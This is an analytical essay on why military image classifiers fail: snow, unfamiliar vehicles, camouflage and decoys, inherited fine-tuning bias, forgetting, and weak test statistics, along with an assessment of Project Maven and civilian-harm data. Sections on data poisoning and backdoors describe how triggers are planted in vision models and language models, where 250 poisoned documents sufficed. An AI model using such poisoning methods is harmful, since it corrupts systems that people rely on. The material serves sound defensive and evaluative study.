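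The version with all layers trained was at least as accurate as the untrained model at every level of snow. It lost a larger share of its accuracy because it started with a higher accuracy. Van Woerden and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but for this version the trade-off is mostly a result of how robustness is defined.

The pattern of the covering strongly affected scores. Another model, which scored 81.0% on clear pictures, lost 21.6 points when bars covered about 80% of the image and 60.2 points when rain covered the same share. Bars leave some parts of a vehicle intact, such as a wheel or part of a turret, while rain and snow break up every part. Maps of which pixels influenced a model's answers showed that the influence began to shift towards the background when rain covered only 20% of the picture.

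Accuracy on clear pictures also did not predict how the models would differ in bad weather. Two older CLIP models with different designs both scored 34.8% on clear pictures, but in snow one kept 60.0% of that accuracy and the other only 38.2%.

Grey dots one to three pixels wide imitate snow only crudely, because real snow also whitens the ground, settles on the vehicle and changes what a thermal camera records. The team ran each evaluation only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

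### Maven outside the desert

According to The Kyiv Independent, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Project Maven about 60%, with Maven's figure falling to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter summary of the same report, adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped in other environments. The emphasis on deserts fits Robert Work's decision in 2017 to start with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State.

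Accuracy could drop in snow because the classifier has seen too few snowy tanks, in which case more pictures of them should help. It could also drop because snow hides so much of the tank that the image no longer contains enough information, and then more training pictures would help much less. The soldiers' score in snow would help to show which explanation is right. If they still recognised about 84% of the tanks, the images must have contained enough information.

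These figures are too old to show how well Maven works in December 2026. Earlier figures varied even more. UAS Vision describes a trial in the Middle East, apparently in late 2017, in which the software identified people, cars and types of building in video from a ScanEagle drone. It was right about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% just over a week later, after a handful of updates. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that in new terrain with uncertain conditions, the first generation of models detected objects with an accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%. Those figures come from Katrina Manson's book on Maven, by way of The Intercept. "Accuracy" may mean something different in each case, so the figures don't establish a trend.

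Missing data can't explain all of Maven's early trouble either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. But Kraus writes that when the team brought the software to special forces in Somalia at the end of 2017, the forces found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes be useful. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no one watching the video had seen.

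By 2022, Maven was helping the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps find Russian equipment. The corps passed 70 possible targets to Ukraine on some days and 267 on its busiest. These counts are evidence that soldiers found the whole system useful, but the counts don't measure how often the classifier was right, because people checked and selected the targets.

### Objects that belong to no class

Snow changes the appearance of objects in a class the designer has listed, but a new type of vehicle belongs to none of the listed classes. An ordinary classifier will still assign it to one of them.

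The arithmetic of the scores makes this hard to notice. Before a typical classifier gives its scores, it computes a raw number for each class, which can be positive or negative. It then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides the results by their sum, so that the scores add up to 1. Take two invented vehicles:

| | Raw numbers for tank, truck, car | Scores for tank, truck, car |
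|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tank | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar vehicle | −6, −9, −10 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 |

The low raw numbers for the unfamiliar vehicle suggest that it doesn't look much like anything on the list. But the scores depend only on the differences between the raw numbers, and those differences are the same in both rows, so the operator sees "tank, 94%" in both cases.

Designers can avoid this by letting the classifier reject an image instead of naming a class. The simplest method is to reject any image whose highest score is below a threshold, say 0.80. This catches some blurred and ambiguous vehicles but misses the unfamiliar one in the table. The confident false detections collected in *From COCO to COCO-FP* show that such mistakes occur in practice.

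A threshold on the raw numbers would separate the two vehicles in the table. Another option is to reject images whose internal descriptions in the network are too far from those of the training examples. However, training does little to make the network record features that didn't help it distinguish the old classes. If it recognises tanks by their tracks and turrets, its description of a new self-propelled howitzer, which has both, may be very close to its descriptions of tanks.

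Designers can also add an "other" class and fill it with near-miss negatives and assorted objects. This works best for new objects that resemble something in the "other" class. Or they can train several models and reject images on which the models disagree, but models trained on the same pictures may all make the same mistake.

Even a good rejection method can be tiresome to use, because most of the vehicles it rejects may be of known types. Suppose it rejects 95% of unknown vehicles and only 5% of known ones, and one vehicle in 1,000 is of an unknown type. Out of 100,000 vehicles, it rejects 95 of the 100 unknown ones and 4,995 known ones, so 98% of the rejected vehicles are known types. Operators will be tempted to relax the threshold so that the system rejects fewer vehicles. The 95% figure is also doubtful, because testers can only measure it on objects they already have, and the next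 unknown vehicle may look quite different.

Warrior Maven, a defence news site, describes a proposal in which a drone that sees a possible new tank would send its data to a larger system. That system would compare the vehicle with the components of known tanks and consider its heat and surroundings. This might well work for a new tank built much like the old ones. But it needs a working data link, and relying on the surroundings could bring back the shortcut features that designers try to avoid.

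### "Waiter" drones

In the war in Ukraine, a new tactic has caused a similar problem with an object designers already knew about. A "waiter" is a first-person-view drone that its operator lands near a road and leaves on low power until a vehicle passes. Crews who notice one often have only minutes, and sometimes seconds, to react. The drones threaten supply convoys, medical evacuations and, increasingly, civilian transport.

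Existing drone-detection datasets mostly showed drones flying against the sky. *Z-FPV-v1* reports that no public dataset of waiter drones existed, and introduces an initial set of labelled footage. In this footage, the drone lies motionless and camouflaged on the ground, often in the dark, and the camera is at ground level.

A waiter can be the same model of drone that a detector has learned to find in the air, but its different position and behaviour remove much of what made it easy to detect, such as the plain background. Most training pictures of roadside vegetation contain no labelled objects, so a detector would probably treat the waiter as background. Most rejection methods can't help then, because they only assess objects the detector has already found.

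The dataset comes from publicly available videos reposted on social media. The team labelled a few frames by hand, used tracking software to carry the bounding boxes through the frames in between, and corrected the results. The dataset has a single class, so a detector trained on it alone will learn to find waiter drones but not to tell them from other drones.

This is a sensible way to start, but the footage probably leaves out the best-hidden waiting drones, because these videos exist when somebody noticed the drone or its own side filmed it. The licence allows only non-commercial academic research, which rules out offensive use but also excludes a company that wants to build a warning system for ambulances.

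### Opponents who respond to the classifier

Unlike the weather, an enemy may respond to an army's classifier by changing its camouflage, decoys and habits.

Average accuracy is a poor guide because the enemy can change how often each condition occurs. Suppose a detector finds 95% of tanks in the open and 40% of tanks under nets. If one tank in ten has a net, the detector finds 89.5% of them overall. Once the enemy notices which tanks survive and covers all its tanks with nets, the detector finds only 40%, even though its weights and its error rate for each group are unchanged. In the terms of the Waterbirds tests, tanks under nets are the worst group, and the enemy has a reason to move as much of its equipment as possible into that group.

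Camouflage makes a target look like its surroundings, while a decoy is a worthless object that looks like a target. If decoys look exactly like tanks to a given camera and there are three decoys for every tank, the best a classifier can do is give each object a 0.25 probability of being a tank. Adding pictures of decoys to the training set can correct overconfident scores, but it can't help the classifier tell decoys from tanks if their images don't differ.

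A different type of sensor may reveal a camouflaged vehicle. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, argue that camouflage can't suppress every physical cue at once. They mounted several cameras on a drone. One records narrow bands of near-infrared light, which can reveal that a net isn't made of leaves. Another measures polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which depends on a surface's material and roughness. A thermal camera records heat.

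Each camera has its own detector. The software matches the boxes from two detectors by how much they overlap, then uses the third as a further check. The vehicles cover only 0.014% to 0.031% of the image, so a square one in an image of 2,048 by 1,088 pixels would be about 18 to 26 pixels on a side. The system reached an average precision of 82.7% on the team's own dataset, which has 3,726 sets of images and five categories of camouflaged vehicle.

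This is a strong result for such small objects, and it supports combining sensors, but it doesn't measure what happens when the enemy learns about the cameras. Wang and colleagues point out that some fabrics weaken the polarisation signal, that special coatings and heat management reduce the thermal one, and that changing light makes the near-infrared bands less reliable. Hiding from all three is harder than fooling an ordinary camera, but not necessarily impossible.

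### What the Airwars figures can establish

In November 2026, Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, published an analysis of US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, which cover two years on either side:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
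| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the earlier figure rests on only about nine strikes, so chance may explain part of the difference.

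Maven was one of several changes. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

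Special forces disconnected the software at first, so the period "after Maven" includes strikes that Maven can't have influenced. Nobody outside the military knows how many, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

Even with better records, researchers would have to separate two ways a classifier can contribute to civilian deaths. It can mistake civilians for fighters, or it can work as intended and find more targets, which may lead commanders to order more strikes. The analysis reasonably treats the rise in strikes as consistent with Maven's goals, but more accurate labels would not address the effect of finding more targets.

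According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. People watching the video had missed it, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

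If this account is right, the classifier correctly detected a vehicle. The label "vehicle" didn't identify the people inside, and no choice of training pictures could have enabled the classifier to do so if the men looked like any others driving at night.

Even when an official confirms that AI was involved in a strike, its role can be hard to establish. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that computer vision had helped to identify the targets of strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command has since been less definite about AI's role, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). To determine whether the classifier contributed to al-Rawi's death, an investigator would need to know its output, what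 else the analysts knew, and whether they would have chosen the same target without it.

The analysis found no evidence for claims that Maven reduced harm or made strikes more accurate. Palantir, which makes the platform soldiers now use to access Maven, calls its technology "critical" to protecting civilians, but the data can't support that claim either.

### "Known unknowns", and how far better data can help

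In *Known Unknowns*, a report for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2021) argues that failures from missing data are unavoidable in war. An autonomous system performs as its designers intend only if the data it collects in use resembles the data they developed and tested it on. Battlefields are harsh, change quickly and contain people who want the system to fail, so some of the data will be different. We can therefore know in advance that the system will fail at some point, but not how.

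People can guard against a known fault more easily than an unforeseeable one. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 demonstration of software that was supposed to distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers who had watched this would know to be careful when using the software around trees. But if a thermal system mistook a cluster of radiators for people, and had never done so in testing, they would have no particular reason to doubt it. Holland Michel adds that the error could spread. If a reconnaissance drone wrongly reports that an area is probably free of civilians, soldiers acting on the report may not have time to check it.

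The argument shows that some failures will happen, but not how many. A system that fails once in ten uses and one that fails once in a million both have "known unknowns". The usual reply is that wider training data and faster updates can make the gap small enough to accept, as with other imperfect equipment.

There is good evidence that wider data helps. In the study by van Woerden and colleagues, two models of about the same size had different pretraining. The one with better data and more varied alterations scored 81.0% on clear pictures instead of 55.6%, and also kept more of its accuracy in snow. (It worked with larger images as well, so the data may not deserve all the credit.)

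A simple method by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next example belongs to an unseen type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of examples. If a team has labelled 10,000 vehicles and 40 of them are the only ones of their type, the chance is about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. This figure normally falls as the collection grows. But the estimate assumes that the next vehicle comes from the same source as the others. It would not have predicted waiter drones, because they were a new tactic rather than a rare item that earlier samples happened to miss.

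Faster updates are the better answer to new tactics. Maven, for example, reportedly improved from 60% to 80% in just over a week. ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* reports that the US Army's 4th Infantry Division spent a week training models to recognise the old vehicles it uses as targets on a firing range. Its commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said the software then identified one as a tank, which generated a fire mission.

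The division had trained its models to label wrecks as tanks. That label is right on a firing range, but on a battlefield full of destroyed vehicles, the same models might keep reporting tanks that have already been hit.

Whether updates are fast enough also depends on how often the enemy changes its methods. If the enemy changes its camouflage every eight weeks and an update takes two weeks to reach the field, the classifier is out of date a quarter of the time. If the enemy starts changing it every three weeks and updates still take two, the classifier is out of date two-thirds of the time.

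Those two weeks begin only once someone notices the problem. False alarms are fairly easy to notice, because an operator sees a box around a haystack. A tank that the detector misses produces no box, so the developers may not hear about it until another sensor finds the tank or the tank opens fire.

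## Data chosen by others, and learning after deployment

Updating a detector quickly usually means starting from an existing model. So does building the first version, because few armies have enough labelled pictures to train a detector from random weights. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoDetect* that developing military detectors without pretrained models or public datasets is extremely time-consuming and sometimes impossible. The designer of such a system may therefore choose only the last few thousand training examples, after people outside the project have chosen the first million.

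### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as ordinary training, but it starts from weights that are already useful. The designer usually replaces the network's last layer, which turns its internal description of a picture into scores for the old classes. The training program then adjusts either the new layer alone or the whole network.

A model with two inputs can illustrate what may survive fine-tuning. The first input, shape, is +1 for a tank and −1 for anything else, and the second is 2 if the picture contains a chain-link fence and 0 otherwise. Suppose the pretraining pictures often showed tanks behind fences, so the model learned a weight of 0.2 on shape and 0.8 on fences. An army then fine-tunes the model on its own pictures, none of which contain a fence.

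Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, as in the example with shape and brightness. The fence input is 0 in every fine-tuning picture, so its weight stays at 0.8. The weight on shape rises to 1, and the model gets all of these pictures right. In the field, a tractor behind a fence produces −1 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6, so the model classifies it as a tank. A model trained only on the army's pictures, with both weights starting at zero, would have produced −1.

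*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for linear models in general and then demonstrates the effect in deep networks. The researchers fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. ImageNet has classes for chain-link fences and tennis balls, but CIFAR-10 does not. When the researchers laid a chain-link pattern or a yellow circle over the CIFAR-10 test pictures, the fine-tuned networks' answers skewed towards certain classes, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 still spread their answers almost evenly. An engineer could not have found the cause by searching the CIFAR-10 training pictures.

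In another experiment, the team pretrained networks on pictures in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did, then fine-tuned them on pictures without people. The networks' answers still depended heavily on whether a person was present, even when the team retrained every layer.

Some inherited cues are invisible to people. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that pretrained networks pick up traces of camera settings and image compression because these correlate with the subject of the picture. In one huge web collection, for example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The team recompressed ImageNet pictures, varying how often the compression settings matched the class. The more often they matched, the more the settings influenced the network's answers. Frequent matches lowered accuracy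 on ordinary test pictures but raised it on test pictures with the same link between settings and class. A held-out test from the same source would therefore have given the highest scores to the networks that did worst on ordinary pictures.

An army could create such a match by photographing its own tanks with one camera and collecting pictures of enemy tanks from the internet. However, Stojnić and colleagues found that training on a combination of blurred, greyscale and recoloured copies greatly reduced the sensitivity, at least in networks trained with those copies from the start.

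### Correcting an inherited association

The designer can often repair the damage with the fine-tuning data. In the example with fences, a few pictures of tractors behind fences would push the fence weight to zero. Wang and Russakovsky found in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) that fine-tuned models inherit biases, but fairly small changes to the fine-tuning set can correct them, often with little loss of performance.

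Fine-tuning data can remove a bias learned in pretraining, but how well this works depends on how much of the network the designer retrains. Salman and colleagues planted a mark in some of the pretraining pictures, then made it appear equally often in every class of the fine-tuning set. Retraining the whole network removed its dependence on the mark, but retraining only the last layer did not remove it completely.

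The amount of new data also seems to matter. According to *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023), models kept more of their pretraining biases after fine-tuning on COCO than on Open Images, a much larger collection. Military datasets are often far smaller than either.

Correcting a learned association also requires pictures that break it, and the new data may reinforce it instead. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined one component of a pretrained network that responded to annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. The component responded to them in 61.5% of the images before the whole network was fine-tuned and 62.5% afterward. The paper attributes this to the annotations following consistent conventions, so that reading them helps with the task. These figures describe a single component and don't measure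 how often the annotations changed a diagnosis.

A network's internal features can still distinguish a class after it is removed from the list of answers. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) tested methods for erasing classes by training new classifiers on the networks' internal features. The new classifiers could still recognize dogs using features from a model retrained without dogs and the other erased classes, presumably because features learned from other objects were good enough. (The paper's own erasing method prevented this.) A developer therefore can't rely on leaving "person" off the list to prevent a detector from being used against people, because another developer may be able to add the class back.

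### Trusting other people's pictures

The fine-tuning pictures may also come from others. Livingstone reports that British companies can train on frames that Ukraine selected. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that Enabled Intelligence's half a million hours of war footage are meant for models that guide autonomous drone swarms. Developers also collect pictures from the web, where anyone can post them.

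A buyer can check a random sample of the labels, which works well for common mistakes. If 1% of a million labels are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten errors. But if someone has deliberately corrupted 100 of the million pictures, a sample of that size has less than a 10% chance of including any of them.

Kostopoulos (2019), in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, lists several ways an adversary might interfere with military data. The data could be modified in a cyberattack, intercepted in transit, or already deceptive when it is collected. Even pictures that an army takes itself can be deceptive. If a decoy tank fools the annotators, they will label it "tank", and the detector will learn to report decoys as tanks.

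### How much poisoned data it takes

In data poisoning, someone corrupts training examples to change the trained model. Crude poisoning makes the model worse overall, which ordinary testing should reveal. A *backdoor* is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular cue, called a trigger. If the held-out images don't contain the trigger, the test score may hardly change.

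In other attacks, the attacker tries to change the answer for a few specific images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, note that these attacks leave no trace in the overall distribution of the data. Some images are also much easier to attack than others, so an average success rate is a poor guide to how vulnerable any one image is. They recommend that defenders identify the most vulnerable images in advance and protect those.

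Recent work on language models suggests that the corrupted share can be tiny. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents, but not 100, were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

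If the number of corrupted examples matters more than their share, a developer can't weaken the attack by adding clean data. But it's unclear how far this applies to detectors. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues poisoned a small dataset of military and civilian vehicles, and their attack worked only when they had corrupted a substantial part of it. At the highest level of corruption they tried, it succeeded about half the time at best. The detectors' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also fell on clean pictures from about 95% to between 62% and 77%, a drop that a developer would probably notice.

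These results may conflict less than they appear to. The vehicle dataset has only 1,456 pictures, so a modest number of corrupted ones makes up a large share. The tasks also differ, since producing gibberish is an unusual behaviour that a model can learn separately, while wrong vehicle labels contradict the correct ones.

Poisoning can also reach an army through a pretrained model. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that developers often rely on vision models of uncertain origin. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, planted associations survived fine-tuning even when only a small fraction of the pretraining pictures contained them.

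### How well defences work

Some defences score very well in tests. A program described in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguished poisoned pictures of traffic signs from clean ones with over 99% accuracy, after training on examples of the same type of poisoning. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports precision above 90% against known attacks designed to evade such defences.

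Liezenga and colleagues built a defence that doesn't need examples of poisoning. They trained a network to compress ordinary photographs and redraw them. The network redraws unusual patches badly, so a large error in one part of a picture may be a sign of poisoning. Given one poisoned and one clean picture from the vehicle dataset, the method rated the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94% of the time.

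Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give reasons to doubt that such results carry over to other settings. They reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors and found that over 73% had tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny pictures. Only about 20% had used ImageNet-1K, which is much closer to what a military camera records. In more than 3,000 experiments, the team found that defences that worked on the tiny pictures often failed on ImageNet-1K, and some did not finish within ten hours. Two of the most consistent defences reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet-1K pictures to nearly zero, but a defence called Metasift kept it at about 71% while three types of attack succeeded no more than 0.7% of the time. The team used every defence with its default settings, so careful tuning might improve the others.

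If poisoning is rare, most of the pictures that a filter flags will be clean, just as most of the vehicles that a rejection method rejects are of known types. False alarms matter less here than in the field, because the developer can discard every flagged picture. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of clean pictures, the developer loses about 1% of the data. But a filter for unusual pictures may also discard pictures of rare vehicles and odd camouflage, which are the examples a detector most needs.

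### Frozen models and models that keep learning

The simplest policy after deployment is to freeze the system, so that the weights in the field are the ones the developers tested. Developers can also retrain it periodically, collecting new examples and then training, reviewing and releasing a new version. A third option is continuous learning, in which the weights change while soldiers use the system. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports that militaries are increasingly considering real-time learning so that drones can adapt to new threats.

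Federated learning trains a model on pictures from many places without collecting them in one place. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own pictures and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server. The server combines them, usually as an average weighted by how many examples each device has, and sends out the new model. This suits armies because combat footage is often too sensitive to move and too difficult to transmit, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*. The article describes a plan by two companies, Scaleout and AI Verse, to combine federated learning with simulated images for counter-drone and surveillance models.

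The designer gives up a lot of control in exchange. Suppose bases in the desert supply 9,000 pictures and a base in the snow supplies 1,000. Training on the desert pictures lowers one weight by 0.1, and training on the snow pictures raises it by 0.5. The average change, weighted by the number of pictures, is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.04, so the weight moves in the wrong direction for the snow. Nobody chose these proportions, which depend on how many pictures each base recorded. The designer also can't inspect the pictures, which makes poisoned or badly labelled examples harder to find.

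Learning in the field still requires labels, and soldiers rarely have time to draw boxes around objects in images. If the system uses its own confident detections as labels, a haystack it mistakes for a truck becomes a training example of a truck.

### How new training erases old abilities

When developers fine-tune a model only on new pictures, training no longer penalises mistakes on the old ones. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability *catastrophic forgetting*.

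Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, measured forgetting in a detector that finds drones in thermal video. They trained it on three datasets, one after another. The first mostly shows drones of ordinary size, and the second is fairly similar but more varied. In the third, 88% of the drones are tiny, with an area smaller than a 16-by-16-pixel square, and none are large. The table gives average precision, in per cent, on held-out images from the first dataset.

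| Size of drone in the image | After the first dataset | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Small | 57.9 | 55.9 | 6.0 |
| Normal | 71.9 | 68.4 | 7.9 |
| Large | 46.1 | 49.4 | 0.0 |
| All | 67.3 | 64.0 | 6.8 |

In the third round of training, the detector lost nine-tenths of its original ability and reached only 8.3% on the new dataset. It lost almost all of its ability to find large drones during the first pass through the new pictures.

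The weights that training adjusts changed less in the third round than in the second, but the detector forgot about 17 times as much. Engineers can't judge an update by how much it changes the weights, because a small change can have large effects on pictures that the new data doesn't include. Developers therefore have to test the old abilities again after every update. Such testing is manageable with periodic retraining, but a system that learns continuously may no longer be the one the reviewers approved. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* asks the Pentagon to define how its senior review should handle retrained models.

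Fine-tuning can preserve an unwanted link to fences and also erase the ability to find large drones, because the new examples only determine how the model should respond to pictures like themselves. Its other responses can stay the same or change as a side effect. In the model with two inputs, the fence weight had no other role, so fine-tuning left it unchanged. In a deep network, most weights affect many kinds of picture, so adjusting them for tiny drones can change the response to large ones.

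### Ways to limit forgetting

One remedy, called replay, is to mix some old examples into the new training data. Nguyen and colleagues added 300 pictures from the first dataset, about 0.2% of its training frames, with equal numbers for each of the four sizes. When they chose the pictures with a special selection method, the final score on the first dataset was about 36%, compared with 6.8% without replay. When they chose at random within each size, it was about 45%, so covering all the sizes seems to have mattered more than the selection method. They ran each version only once.

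In the second round, the team had instead penalised the detector when its outputs differed from the old model's, a technique called distillation. The detector kept 95% of its original score. But the team never ran that round without distillation, and the second dataset resembled the first, so it's unclear how much the technique helped.

Replay has worked on very small devices too. *Latent Replay Detection* (2026) reports 85.3% forgetting with plain fine-tuning. In another of its tests, a detector with replay learned new classes while its score on the old ones rose slightly, from 16.2% to 17.3%, though both scores are low.

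Developers who use replay can also control the system in advance by choosing which old examples it trains on again. *Learning on the Fly* (2026) compares several rules for making this choice for indoor drones, such as selecting at random and picking the old images that the current model handles worst. But developers can only replay images they have. A team that downloaded a pretrained model may not have its training set, and British companies can't take frames out of Ukraine's platform.

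Another option is to freeze most of the network and retrain only a small part. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) reports that an inspection system built this way forgot nothing on two industrial benchmarks. But freezing also keeps any unwanted associations from earlier training, as Salman and colleagues found when they retrained only the last layer.

### The cost of not updating

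A frozen model avoids forgetting, but it can become useless as tactics change. After its second round of training, Nguyen and colleagues' detector scored 0.1% on tiny drones in the second dataset. An army that kept this version because its old abilities were intact would have almost no defence against drones that look tiny to the camera because they are small or far away.

Whether an update is worthwhile depends partly on how common the new objects are. Say the old model finds 90% of familiar drones and 10% of new ones, while the updated model finds 80% and 60%. If new drones make up a share q of the total, the two models find equally many when

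0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q

which gives q = 1/6, or about 17%. Below that share, the old model finds more drones overall. An army may still prefer the update at 5% if the new drones are the ones that kill people, or reject it at 30% if it raises more false alarms near civilians.

Developers can sometimes postpone the choice by running both the old and new models and reporting whatever either one finds. This keeps the old model's abilities while soldiers find out how good the new one is, but it takes more computing power, and the operator gets the false alarms from both.

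## Checking what was learned before deployment

An army may freeze its detector or update it every week, but either way someone has to decide before each release whether the new version is good enough. The usual evidence is the error rate on held-out test images. That rate carries over to the field only if there is no distribution shift and the test images are a random sample of what the camera will see. The results must also be independent, so that a mistake on one image doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. The labels must be correct, and the test images must not have been used to choose between versions.

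### How much a test without mistakes supports

Suppose these conditions hold and a system makes no mistakes in n trials. Its true error rate, p, may still be above zero, since a system that fails once in 1,000 trials will usually get through 100 without a mistake. The chance of n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the error rate at which such a result would happen only 5% of the time, we solve

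(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if a system makes no mistakes in 300 trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a mistake. "95% confident" means that a system with an error rate above the limit would make at least one mistake in at least 95% of such tests. The chance that this particular system is below the limit also depends on how good such systems usually are, so it may not be 95%.

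A single mistake raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so 300 trials with one mistake support only 1.6%.

Even an error rate of one in 10,000 may be too high for a detector that examines video. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm in one frame out of 10,000 means one every five and a half minutes on average. A test also puts a much weaker limit on the error rate for rare objects. If one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, a test on 30,000 vehicles includes about 30 ambulances. If the detector gets them all right, the test shows only that its error rate for ambulances is probably below 10%.

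Developers can also spoil a test by using it too often. Suppose they try 20 versions of a system, each with a true error rate of 1%, on the same 300 images. Each version has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 63%. The developers will pick that version, although it's no better than the others.

### Why video frames count for less than they seem to

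Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a truck in one will probably miss it in the next. If the error rate is 4% and the correlation between mistakes in two frames of the same video is 0.5, a mistake in one frame raises the chance of a mistake in the other from 4% to 52%.

To see what this does to a test, count each mistake as 1 and each correct result as 0, and call the variance of a single result v. If the m frames of a video were independent, the variance of their total would be m · v. Correlation adds ρ · v for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of frames, which brings the total to

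m · v · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The variance is larger by the factor in square brackets, so the frames give only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of frames = number of frames ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

A widely used US Army collection of thermal video has 18 one-minute videos of each vehicle. Each video has 1,800 frames, for a total of 32,400 frames per vehicle. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 900.5 and the effective number of frames is about 36, or two per video. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to a test with no mistakes.

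| Assumed correlation ρ | Effective number of frames | Error rate supported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,400 | 0.009% |
| 0.01 | 1,706 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 179 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 8% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 removes 95% of the apparent evidence. The real correlation for a given detector might be higher or lower than 0.5, and it can't be estimated from a test without mistakes, because there are no mistakes to compare. Combining the two formulas also gives only a rough estimate. But adding frames to the same 18 videos clearly helps very little. If ρ is 0.5, even an hour-long video is worth only two independent frames, so the money is better spent on filming more vehicles in more places.

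### Testing near and testing far

In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) used this collection to train detectors on a T-72 tank, another military vehicle, a pickup truck and an SUV. YOLOatr is their modified version of YOLOv5s, a small general-purpose detector. The Army had filmed each vehicle driving in a circle in a desert, by day and by night, at nine distances from 1 to 5 kilometres. The team trained on images from 1.0 to 2.5 kilometres, then tested on other images from those distances and on images from 3.0 kilometres. The scores are average precision at an overlap of 0.5.

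| Detector | Same distances as in training | 3.0 km |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 99.4% | 26.3% |
| YOLOatr | 99.6% | 37.7% |

(The paper's text gives 27.1% for YOLOv5s at 3.0 kilometres, but the gain of 11.4 points that it reports for YOLOatr matches the 26.3% in its table.)

The collection has only one daytime and one night-time video of each vehicle at each distance. The test images from the training distances must therefore have come from the same videos as the training images, and some may have been recorded a thirtieth of a second from a training image. The paper's abstract reports only the score on these test images, 99.6%, which is weak evidence that the detector would recognise a T-72 anywhere else.

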